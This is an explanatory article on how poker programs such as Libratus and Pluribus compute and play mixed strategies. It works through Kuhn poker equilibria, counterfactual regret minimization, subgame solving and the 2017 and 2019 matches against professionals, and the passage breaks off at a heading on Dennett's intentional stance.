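# Mixed strategies in poker AIs such as Libratus and Pluribus, and the limits of predicting their moves

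## Why the best poker play is random

A mixed strategy is a plan for choosing actions at random with set probabilities. The strongest play in poker, as in most games where players hide information from one another, is a mixed strategy. A perfect player holding the same cards in the same situation would sometimes bet and sometimes hold back. Libratus, a program that beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus, which beat them at six-player tables in 2019, both choose their actions this way. Both programs play to win chips, but an observer who knows that goal and the rules, and assumes the program plays well, still can't narrow its choice to a single move. A goal-based model is a forecast made from only those three things, without looking inside the player. How well such a model can predict play in poker depends on where the randomness comes from, as a game with three cards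 can show.

### The rules that matter

Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on another poker program of the same period, sets out the rules of the two-player version. Each hand begins with two forced bets, the small blind from the dealer and the big blind, twice as large, from the opponent. Each player then receives two cards that the opponent cannot see, and a first round of betting follows. Three shared cards then come face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each deal.

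On their turn, a player can fold, giving up the hand and the pot; call, matching the opponent's last bet; or raise, matching it and adding more. When there is no bet to match, a call is known as a "check" and a raise as a "bet". "No-limit" means that a player can bet up to all the chips they have available for the hand. If nobody folds, both players show their cards after the last round, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. The dealer acts first before the flop and second afterwards, and the players swap roles after every hand.

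Poker stakes range from cents to thousands of dollars, so researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, written mbb/game. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, the average of a lost big blind (1,000) and a lost small blind (500). Moravčík and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/game.

Private cards make poker hard to reason about. Before the flop, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs drawn from the 50 cards that a player cannot see. Because these 1,225 situations differ only in what is hidden from the player, the player cannot tell them apart and has to follow the same plan in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. The opponent's possible hands, each with its probability, make up the opponent's range. A bet shifts the bettor's range, because players are more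 likely to bet with some hands than with others, and an attentive opponent will notice.

A pure strategy names one action for every information set. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a mixed strategy as one that assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player draws one of them before the game. Poker programs use a more convenient form, called a behavioural strategy, which sets separate probabilities for the actions at each information set. The two forms are equivalent for players who remember their own cards and moves, so "mixed strategy" can refer to both. A mixed strategy's support is the set of actions it plays with probability above zero.

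### A fixed choice and an opponent who learns it

In a game of rock-paper-scissors where the winner of each round takes one chip from the loser, a player who always picks rock will lose a chip every round once the opponent notices and switches to paper. Always picking paper is here the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given, known strategy. Smaller habits can also be exploited, though for less. If a player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always picks paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, gaining an average of a tenth of a chip per round. A player can rule out such gains only by picking each move at random with equal probability.

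A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each move at random with probability one third. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors has none in pure strategies, because a player who is losing or tying with a fixed choice could switch to a winning one.

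The game is also zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, the average result each side can guarantee itself, and here it is zero for both. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses on average to an opponent who plays the best response than an equilibrium strategy would. Always picking rock has an exploitability of one chip per round, the 40-30-30 mix a tenth of a chip, and equal thirds zero.

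A player can be exploitable for a long time without it showing in the results. In rock-paper-scissors, always picking rock breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, as does every other strategy. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells poker-training software, distinguishes two kinds of error. The first is choosing an action that an equilibrium strategy would never choose and that loses money even to an opponent who never adapts. The second, called a frequency mistake, is choosing only actions that the equilibrium strategy uses, but in the wrong proportions. Every error in rock-paper-scissors is of this second kind, which loses nothing until an opponent exploits it.

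Real poker programs have had large weaknesses of both sorts. Moravčík and colleagues report results for four programs from the annual computer poker competition, tested with a method that uses a program's probabilities to search for a profitable reply. All four could be beaten by more than 3,000 mbb/game, which is four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

### Kuhn poker

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for anyone to work through by hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn simplified poker enough to calculate every optimal strategy exactly. His game has only twelve information sets, six for each player, but still includes bluffing.

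The deck has three cards, a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K). Each player antes 1 chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets 1 chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can also check or bet 1 chip, and if the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses 2 chips if a bet is called, and 1 chip otherwise.

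Nobody should call with J, which cannot win, or fold K, which cannot lose. But no pair of pure strategies is stable. Suppose the first player opens with a bet only when holding K. A second player with Q should then fold to every bet. But if the second player always folds Q, the first player should bet J as well, since this cuts the average loss with J from 1 chip to half a chip. Once the first player always bets both J and K, a second player with Q should always call. Every bluff with J then loses 2 chips, so the first player should stop bluffing, and the cycle repeats. If the first player never opens with a bet, the same cycle starts one move later, between the second player's bluffs with J and the first player's calls with Q.

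The mixed solution is stable. It contains a number *a*, which the first player may set anywhere from 0 to 1/3.

| Situation | Holding J | Holding Q | Holding K |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | bet with probability *a* | check | bet with probability 3*a* |
| First player, after checking and then facing a bet | fold | call with probability *a* + 1/3 | call |
| Second player, after a check | bet with probability 1/3 | check | bet |
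| Second player, facing a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

The second player has no such freedom and must use the two probabilities of 1/3 in the table. With these strategies the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so the value of the game is −1/18 to the first player and +1/18 to the second. Kuhn attributed the disadvantage to having to take the initiative. The family of strategies in the table is complete, as *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes in restating it. A numerical check in *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) at 40 settings of *a* found that neither player could gain by deviating, to within rounding error.

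### Where the frequencies come from

The first player bets K three times as often as J. The reason lies in the position of a second player who holds Q and faces a bet. The first player must have J or K, and the deal makes these equally likely. Write *x* for the probability that the first player bets J and *y* for the probability of betting K. Folding costs the second player the ante, a result of −1. Calling wins 2 against J and loses 2 against K, which averages

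(2*x* − 2*y*) / (*x* + *y*).

Setting this equal to −1 gives 2*x* − 2*y* = −*x* − *y*, so *y* = 3*x*. With one bluff for every three strong bets, the second player does equally well by calling and by folding. Poker players get the same ratio by noting that a call costs 1 chip to win the 3 already in the pot, so it breaks even when it wins one time in four. If the first player bluffed less than this, the second player would fold every Q and the strong bets would earn less. With more bluffs, the second player would call with every Q and the bluffs would lose.

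Now suppose the first player holds J. Checking always loses 1 chip, because a second player with Q checks and wins the showdown, and a second player with K bets and wins when the first player folds. If the first player bets, a second player with Q folds two times in three, which wins the first player 1 chip, and calls one time in three, which loses 2, so the bluff averages 0 against Q. A second player with K always calls, and the bluff loses 2. Since Q and K are equally likely, betting also loses 1 chip on average.

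A first player with J, facing an opponent who plays the equilibrium, earns −1 on average whether they always bluff, always check, or mix the two at any rate. The right bluffing frequency therefore depends on the opponent's incentives rather than the first player's own winnings. The first player has to make one bluff for every three strong bets, because any other ratio would give a second player with Q a clear best reply.

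Game theorists call this condition indifference. At equilibrium, every action a player sometimes takes earns that player the same on average. Nash showed in his paper that a strategy can be part of an equilibrium only if it never uses an action that earns less than the best one available, so any actions it does use must tie. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, stress that indifference is a result of equilibrium and not an extra assumption about how players feel. The frequencies still matter, but the player who chooses them cannot see their importance in the average winnings of each action.

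The other numbers in the table come out in the same way. Take the first player's calls with Q, and let *q* be their probability. They must make a second player with J indifferent between bluffing and checking after the first player has checked. Compared with checking, which always loses 1, a bluff gains 2 chips if the first player has Q and folds, and it costs 1 extra chip if the first player calls with Q or K. A first player with Q always checks at the start, while one with K checks only with probability 1 − 3*a*. The bluff therefore breaks even when

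2(1 − *q*) − *q* − (1 − 3*a*) = 0,

which gives *q* = *a* + 1/3. The more often the first player opens with a bet on K, the fewer kings remain among the hands that check. Bluffing into a check then becomes more tempting, and the first player has to call with Q more often to take the temptation away. Two decisions that never occur in the same hand, one with K and one with Q, are tied together by what the opponent can infer.

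The first player averages −1 with J. With Q, checking averages −1/3 and betting averages −1/2, so the first player never opens with a bet on Q. With K, both actions average +7/6. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the game's value to the first player is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18. Any *a* from 0 to 1/3 gives this result against a second player at equilibrium, so we can't predict which one a player will use just from knowing that the player wants to win chips. This is one reason to doubt how well a goal-based model can predict moves.

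The first player's actions vary a good deal with *a*. When *a* is 0, the first player never opens with a bet. When it is 1/3, the first player always bets K and bluffs with J a third of the time. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to exploit weak play, uses this version as its equilibrium opponent. In between, the first player sometimes bets the worst card and sometimes checks the best one. Guazzini and Vilone (2009), in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, recall that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had found two motives for bluffing, to look strong when weak and to look weak when strong. Kuhn's solution contains both kinds of bluff, and both follow from arithmetic alone.

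Hold'em works on the same principle with far more hands. In the simplest case, described by Brown and Sandholm (2019) in their paper on Pluribus, a player bets only with the best possible hand, so opponents learn to fold to every bet and the hand wins very little. The player therefore needs to bet some weaker hands too. Wang and colleagues describe mixing as a way to control how much information an action gives away. They note that a player may therefore check a fairly strong hand because it does well in a showdown without further betting, but bet a weaker one because the betting range has too few bluffs, which surprises people who judge one hand at a time.

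### What equilibrium play guarantees, and to whom

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. By definition, the opponent cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium. Since one player loses only what the other gains, no change by the opponent can push the equilibrium player below the value. In Kuhn poker, a second player who follows the table above will average at least 1/18 of a chip per hand. In hold'em, the players swap roles after every hand, so any advantage from one seat evens out, and Brown and Sandholm conclude that a player at equilibrium cannot lose in expectation.

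The guarantee holds only on average, so a player can still have bad luck for thousands of hands. It also doesn't ensure the largest possible win. If the second player in Kuhn poker folds Q to every bet, a first player who keeps to the equilibrium gains nothing, because calling and folding with Q give the same average result against that strategy. A first player who notices the folding can bluff with every J, which cuts the average loss with that card from 1 chip to 1/2. Since J comes up in a third of the hands, this adds 1/6 of a chip per hand and turns the first player's average result from −1/18 into +1/9. But bluffing every J also departs from the equilibrium, and a second player who notices can start calling. Equilibrium strategies do profit from some other errors, such as calling a bet with J. Players have many chances to make such errors in poker, which is why a program can win heavily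 without studying its opponent.

The guarantee also holds when the strategy is public. As Guazzini and Vilone point out, a player loses nothing if the opponent finds out the optimal strategy. The player only has to keep the card and the result of each random draw private.

The proof fails with three or more players. A player using an equilibrium strategy can lose chips when an opponent changes strategy, even if that opponent gains nothing, because the chips can go to a third player. This happens in a three-player version of Kuhn poker with a four-card deck, where in a known family of equilibria the second player can shift winnings between the other two without losing chips or leaving equilibrium. Players may also choose strategies from different equilibria. Nash showed that this is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with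 any equilibrium strategy for the other. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how this fails in a larger group. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players evenly, so players who each choose one independently will probably end up badly spaced. Six-player poker lacks the two-player guarantees too, so even a player who managed to compute an equilibrium strategy could lose on average.

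### Chess, and when chance is unnecessary

In chess both players see the whole board, and an optimal pure strategy exists, meaning one that doesn't use randomness. In principle, a player can find it by working backwards from finished games, which are wins, losses or draws, and labeling each earlier position with the best result the player to move can reach. At every position at least one move achieves that result, and a player can choose it every time. Nobody has the computing power to do this for the full game, but the strategy still exists. An opponent who knows the move in advance gains nothing, because they would see it before replying anyway and it is the best move even against a perfect reply. A player may choose randomly between equally good moves but doesn't need to.

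Dice alone do not make random play necessary. Guazzini and Vilone group Monopoly with chess as games in which the players see everything. Monopoly's dice make the future equally uncertain for all players, and the same backward reasoning works with averages in place of certain results. Rock-paper-scissors has no dice, yet it calls for random play because each player must choose without seeing the other's choice. A player needs a mixed strategy when they know something the other does not and could give it away by acting predictably.

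Even with hidden cards, players do not always need to randomize. Kuhn also solved his game for other bet sizes, and when the bet is twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. A first player who bluffs with J by betting 2 chips wins 1 if the opponent folds Q and loses 3 if the opponent has K. That averages −1, which is no better than checking, even if the opponent always folds Q. Bluffing no longer gains anything, so neither player needs to call with Q to deter it. In this equilibrium, the first player always checks, the second player bets only with K, and the value of the game is zero.

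## How Libratus and Pluribus compute and carry out random play

Kuhn could work out his game by hand because it has only twelve information sets. Libratus and Pluribus find their mixed strategies by playing simulated hands against copies of themselves and keeping a running total for every action they could have taken. These totals determine when and how often the programs bluff. Neither program learned from records of human play, and nobody programmed either to bluff at a particular rate.

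### Regret matching

For each action, the program keeps a running total that game theorists call regret. After each round, it works out what the action would have earned, subtracts what its mix of actions earned on average, and adds the difference to the total. An action with positive regret would have earned more so far than the program's mix did.

Regret matching turns these totals into probabilities for the next round. It gives each action with positive regret a probability proportional to that regret, and gives every other action a probability of zero. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. When no action has positive regret, as at the start, all actions get the same probability.

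In this example from Kuhn poker, the first player holds J, and both players begin by choosing evenly between their two actions in every situation. A bet wins 1 chip if the second player folds and loses 2 if the second player calls, which averages −1/2. A check loses 1 chip if the second player also checks. If the second player bets, the first player folds half the time and calls half the time, losing 1.5 chips on average, so checking averages −5/4 overall. The even mix averages −7/8. Betting therefore has a regret of 3/8 and checking a regret of −3/8, so in the second round the first player always bets with J.

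The second player follows the same rule. Calling did better than folding with both Q and K in the first round, so the second player now calls every bet with either card. Each bluff with J therefore loses 2 chips. A check would have lost only 1, because the first player now folds J against a bet. The total regret for checking rises by 1 to 5/8, while the total for betting stays at 3/8, so in the third round the first player bluffs with J three times in eight.

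### Counterfactual regret minimization

A player could in principle apply regret matching to pure strategies, which are complete plans for the game, but the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Each player in Kuhn poker already has 64, from two actions at each of six information sets. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives this growth as the reason regret matching alone is infeasible in even moderately large games of this kind.

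Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, avoids the problem by keeping separate totals at each information set, which in Kuhn poker means twelve numbers per player. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced the method and proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. A program can therefore reduce its regret for the whole game by reducing the regret at each information set.

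CFR is called "counterfactual" because it multiplies each round's regret, before adding it to the total, by the probability that the cards and the opponent would have led to that information set if the player had tried to get there. The player's own choices don't affect this weight, so the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy rarely enters, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. In the example with J, the opponent has not yet acted, so the weight is the same in every round and doesn't affect the probabilities.

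The players' strategies can keep swinging from round to round, as the bluffs with J did when they went from 1/2 to 1 to 3/8, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average of each player's strategies over all the rounds approaches equilibrium. Suppose the first player has won *v* chips per round on average, so the second player has lost *v*. Suppose also that neither player's average regret is above some small number ε, meaning that no fixed strategy would have earned either player more than ε extra per round against what the opponent did. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against an opponent's whole series of strategies as it does against the average of that series. So no strategy earns the first player more than *v* + ε against the second player's average strategy, and no strategy of the second player can hold the first player's average strategy below *v* − ε. If both use their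 average strategies, the first player gets at least *v* − ε and could get at most *v* + ε by changing, so changing gains no more than 2ε. The same holds for the second player. As ε shrinks towards zero, the two averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

The argument relies on one player's winnings being the other's losses, so it gives Pluribus no such guarantee at a six-player table. A rule that sometimes calls for a pure strategy can still produce a mixed one, because a player who always bluffs in some rounds and never in others has an average bluffing rate somewhere in between.

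Zinkevich and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average regret that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that its error in practice is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, though the guarantee does not depend on this.

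Plain CFR goes through every possible sequence of cards and actions in each round, which is infeasible for a large game. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues showed in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* that a program can examine a random sample instead and make the same changes to the regrets on average. The version that Pluribus uses picks one player to update, tries all of that player's actions, and draws the cards and the other players' actions at random. If the two players in a game make about the same number of decisions, the work per round falls to roughly the square root of the size of the game, so a game with a trillion positions takes about a million steps per round. The number of rounds rises only by a constant factor, but the limit on regret holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

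### The blueprint that Libratus starts from

Even sampled CFR cannot handle all of no-limit hold'em, so Libratus first solves a smaller version of the game, which Brown and Sandholm call an abstraction in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The real game allows any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $20,000, but a $101 bet is hardly different from a $100 bet, so the abstraction includes only certain sizes. Most are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which Brown and Sandholm chose by looking at what earlier poker programs had bet.

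The abstraction also groups similar hands into buckets and gives each bucket a single strategy. For example, a flush (five cards of one suit) with a king as its highest card is worth nearly the same as one with a queen. Libratus keeps all hands separate in the first two betting rounds. In the third, it sorts 55 million combinations of private and shared cards into 2.5 million buckets, about 22 to a bucket. In the fourth, it sorts 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million buckets, about 1,900 to a bucket.

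Libratus then uses sampled CFR to compute a strategy for this smaller game, called the blueprint. In roughly the second half of the computation, it often skips actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times faster. The blueprint is detailed for the first two betting rounds and coarse for the last two. In the early rounds, Libratus normally follows it directly, rounding any unfamiliar bet by the opponent to a nearby size. In the late rounds, it uses the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand is worth, and computes a finer strategy during play.

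### Solving the rest of a hand

A chess program needs to consider only the current position and what could follow from it. A poker program that treats the rest of a hand this way can make serious mistakes. Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a game called Coin Toss to explain why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

In a two-player game, only the first player sees how a coin has landed. That player can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents on average if it landed heads and losing 50 cents on average if it landed tails, or play and have the second player guess the side. The first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The second player's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing then earns the first player the same average amount as selling, whichever side the coin landed on, and the game averages zero overall.

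Swapping the two sale prices makes tails the lucky side. The second player should then guess heads 75% of the time, although the payoffs in the guessing game haven't changed. The right frequencies depend on what the first player could have earned by selling, even though that option is gone when the second player guesses.

The most obvious repair is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, work out the opponent's range from that, and solve the rest of the game. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving. Suppose a blueprint for Coin Toss has the first player play three-quarters of the coins that land heads and half of those that land tails. A coin in play then shows heads with probability 3/5, so the solver always guesses heads. A first player who realizes this can sell whenever the coin lands heads and play whenever it lands tails, which earns 75 cents on average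 instead of zero.

Libratus mostly uses a safe method. Its solver adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame, the part of the game still to come. With each possible hand, the opponent can either enter the subgame or leave at once with an alternative payoff, set to the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth there. If the new strategy lets any hand earn more than its alternative payoff, the simulated opponent enters with that hand. The solver must therefore find a strategy that does well against every hand the opponent might hold, including hands that are unlikely under the blueprint. Always guessing heads would fail in Coin Toss because the opponent could enter whenever the coin landed tails.

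Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimated payoff for every hand is within some amount of its true value, the finished strategy is at most twice that amount more exploitable than the best strategy that changes play only in the subgames. Older safe methods used upper limits on the payoffs instead of estimates. They guaranteed a strategy no more exploitable than the blueprint, but tended to produce overcautious play. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still starts from this guarantee in looking for better solutions.

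Libratus also raises the alternative payoff for hands that an opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake. For example, a player dealt a seven and a two of different suits should fold at once. A late-round strategy can let that hand win a little more, because the opponent would already have lost more than that by keeping it. This lets the solver concentrate on hands that a sensible opponent might have. Libratus uses the unsafe method instead of the safe one only once in a hand, when play first reaches the third betting round. The unsafe method has no guarantee, but it often worked well in tests and needed less advance computation.

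When the opponent bets an amount that isn't in the abstraction, such as $150 where the nearest sizes are $100 and $200, Libratus adds that exact bet and solves the subgame again. The alternative payoff is then the most the opponent could have earned by betting one of the sizes already in the abstraction. Libratus does this after each such bet, a procedure Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. In a small test game, this procedure cut exploitability to less than a tenth of what it was when bets were rounded.

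Nested subgame solving contributed more to Libratus's strength than the blueprint did. Brown and Sandholm tested both against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which won the 2016 computer poker competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 15, so the two may have been equally good. With nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 mbb/game, plus or minus 28.

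Moravčík and colleagues developed DeepStack at about the same time as Libratus, and it also re-solves the rest of the hand after each bet. In the first two betting rounds, where Libratus relies on its blueprint, DeepStack searches only part of the way ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the remaining play. DeepStack beat professionals in an online experiment, but Brown and Sandholm note that these players did not specialize in the two-player game.

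### Overnight repairs and changing bet sizes

Rounding the opponent's bets in the early rounds leaves small weaknesses that a team of professionals can search for. Libratus's third component, the self-improver, uses their search to select which ones to fix. After each day's play, it picked three bet sizes from the first betting round that the opponents had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. Overnight, it computed equilibrium-style responses to these bets and added them to the blueprint if they were accurate enough by morning.

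The self-improver mostly did not try to learn the professionals' habits and exploit them, since a program that does this becomes exploitable itself. It took only the bet sizes from them, and the new responses would work against anyone. As a small exception, some responses were calculated for an opponent who always used the new size, and Libratus used these only against a player who did so most of the time. Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals, said in a university video quoted by GeekWire that the program's ability to learn and improve every day surprised him most. Players would find it hard to tell overnight repairs from a program that studies its opponents. Because of these repairs, a record of Libratus's early-round frequencies from the first day would also have been partly out of date by the last.

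Libratus also makes its play harder to predict by randomly shifting its bet sizes, separately from mixing between actions. Before it solves its first subgame in a hand, it raises or lowers all its bet sizes by a random percentage between 0 and 8. It solves the subgame with these new sizes and keeps them for the rest of the hand. If the pot is $1,000 and the standard bet is half the pot, Libratus might bet any amount from $460 to $540. Sandholm writes in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that this makes Libratus difficult to play against because its bet sizes change after every hand.

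Mixing stops opponents from inferring Libratus's cards from its actions. The random shift in bet size makes preparation harder, because opponents who have worked out a reply to a bet of exactly half the pot will rarely face one. It doesn't help hide the cards, since Libratus draws the percentage without regard to them. An observer who knew exactly how often Libratus bets half the pot would still usually get the amount slightly wrong. Brown and Sandholm chose the 8% limit on the shift, which doesn't follow from the goal of winning chips.

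### Why Pluribus cannot search like a chess program

Pluribus also begins with a blueprint from sampled CFR. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at 2019 prices. Carnegie Mellon University, where they built both programs, gives a figure of around 15 million core hours for Libratus in its press release *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

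Pluribus's six-player blueprint is much coarser. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the blueprint sorts all hands into just 200 buckets in each betting round after the first. Pluribus normally follows the blueprint only in the first round, then searches for a better strategy before each later action.

Libratus could search to the end of a hand because it started searching only when few cards and bets remained. With six players there are too many possible continuations, so Pluribus often has to stop partway, as chess programs do. A chess program looks some moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a fixed value, and picks the move that leads to the best value. Brown and Sandholm show why this fails in poker with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses a move and hides it, and then the second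 player chooses.

Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors searches one move ahead and assumes that the second player follows the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth zero, so the search may choose rock every time. But an opponent who notices can always choose paper, which makes rock worth −1. The value of a position in this game depends on how often the first player goes there, so a fixed number can't represent it.

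Pluribus deals with this by letting the players change strategy at the point where the search stops. Each player still in the hand chooses one of four strategies, or a mix of them, for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. The other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus makes each one by multiplying the probability of that action by 5 and then rescaling all the probabilities to total 1. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that leans towards folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. A strategy that is too one-sided now does badly in the search, because an opponent can switch to a continuation that exploits it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent could choose "always paper", so constant rock would no longer appear safe in the search.

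Four continuations are very few compared with all the ways a hand could play out, and there is no proof that they are enough at a six-player table. The evidence that they work is how well Pluribus did against people.

### A strategy for every hand before playing one

The value of betting a strong hand depends on which other hands the player would bet, as with K in Kuhn poker. Pluribus therefore computes how it would play every hand it could be holding before it acts with the one it has.

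Pluribus starts from the view of an observer who sees no private cards. At the start of a hand, it gives each of the 1,326 possible two-card combinations from a 52-card deck the same probability for every player, itself included. It updates these probabilities at the end of each betting round. If two combinations were equally likely, and its strategy always raises with the first but only a quarter of the time with the second, then after a raise the first is four times as likely as the second. Pluribus makes this calculation about its own hand too, although it knows its cards, because its opponents have to reason from what they can see.

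Calculating the opponents' ranges requires their strategies, which Pluribus does not have. It assumes they have been playing the strategy it computed for them, as in unsafe subgame solving. To reduce the risk from this assumption, it starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round, so the calculation also allows for opponents having played differently earlier in that round.

The search then uses CFR to find probabilities for all the hands together, because how often Pluribus should bluff depends on how often it bets strong hands, as in Kuhn poker. In a simple case, two players remain on the last betting round and one bets the size of the pot. The opponent must risk one pot to win two. With a hand that beats only bluffs, the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding if there is one bluff for every two strong bets. This ratio involves more than one hand, so Pluribus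 has to set it across its whole range.

Pluribus looks up the probabilities for its actual cards only after this, and then draws an action at random. The draw is a single line in Brown and Sandholm's pseudocode. Even someone who knew all the computed probabilities and Pluribus's cards could not know in advance which action it would take if more than one had a nonzero probability.

Pluribus then has to stay consistent with the action it has drawn. If an opponent makes an unexpected bet, Pluribus solves the betting round again, and the new solution may differ from the old one even where two actions are equally good. The new solution might never check with a hand that Pluribus has just checked, which would make its later strategy for that hand meaningless. Brown and Sandholm prevent this by fixing the probabilities Pluribus used for its actual hand when it acted, while letting those for its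 other possible hands and for its opponents change.

Pluribus draws its actions from the strategy in the last round of the computation, although the theory of CFR recommends the average over all rounds. The average still contains traces of poor actions from early rounds, but Pluribus keeps it for updating the ranges. Brown and Sandholm accept that playing the last round's strategy could make Pluribus more exploitable in principle, but they consider that strategy too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice.

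### The matches

In January 2017, four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. They shared $200,000 in prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest was divided according to how much better each did than the one who did worst. This gave them a reason to play well even when the team was far behind.

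Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, nearly three times the 50 that a professional might aim for, and it beat each of its four opponents individually. If the hands are treated as independent, the p-value was 0.0002, meaning that a program no better than its opponents would do this well about once in 5,000 such matches. The hands were not fully independent, because both sides changed their play over the 20 days, but Brown and Sandholm reasonably treat such a large margin over so many hands as decisive. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

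The professionals studied the program together throughout the event. Sandholm said in the same release that they began to play more aggressively early in the hand, which he took as an attempt to avoid the late rounds, where Libratus solved each situation afresh. GeekWire also quotes Les as saying that Libratus would bet $19,000 into a pot of about $2,000. Few people bet on that scale, but Libratus chose its bets by what they earned in self-play rather than by custom.

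Pluribus played in two formats in 2019. In the first, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13 who had all won at least $1 million at poker. The players used fixed aliases so that everyone could track how each opponent played, and Brown and Sandholm did not hide which one was Pluribus. The professionals shared $50,000, earning between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25.

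In the second format, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands this way, and Pluribus won an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 mbb/game and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss alone was too small to rule out luck. The copies could not team up against the human because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and did not adapt to them.

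Luck affects poker results so much that 10,000 hands would normally be weak evidence of skill. Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, a method that corrects for lucky cards and for the program's own random draws. It can do this because Pluribus's probabilities for every hand are on record, but nobody knows the probabilities behind a human player's choices. AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine, so the 10,000 hands gave as much information as roughly 90,000 uncorrected ones.

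The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. A 95% interval around the win of 48 runs from about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test of whether the program was better than break-even, and got p-values of 0.028 for the first format and 0.014 for the second. The two results support each other, but the size of Pluribus's advantage remains uncertain.

Pluribus often made donk bets, opening a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Most professionals consider this a mistake. Its play did match their view of limping, which means entering a hand by just calling the big blind. Pluribus tried limping early in its self-play and gradually stopped, except in the small blind's seat, where the player has already put in half the big blind. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals, told the university that Pluribus made several plays that people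 simply do not make, especially in its bet sizes.

Elias said in Carnegie Mellon University's release that Pluribus's "major strength is its ability to use mixed strategies." He added that human players try to do the same, but that most cannot do it perfectly randomly and consistently. This is his impression from playing, reported in publicity from the program's own university, and 5,000 hands are too few to measure how often Pluribus mixed in any particular situation. But it fits the way the program works, because Pluribus makes a fresh random draw each time, whereas a person who wants to bluff one time in three has to avoid being influenced by the last few hands.

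## The case that a player's goal predicts its frequencies

An observer can't know which action Pluribus's random draw will pick, but might still work out the probabilities behind it. Those probabilities come from a calculation about winning chips, which an outsider who knows the rules could in principle repeat. On this view, a goal-based model works in poker much as it does in chess, except that it predicts a probability for each action instead of a single move. Anyone with a record of enough hands can check a forecast that a player will bet a jack one time in three.

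### Dennett's intentional stance

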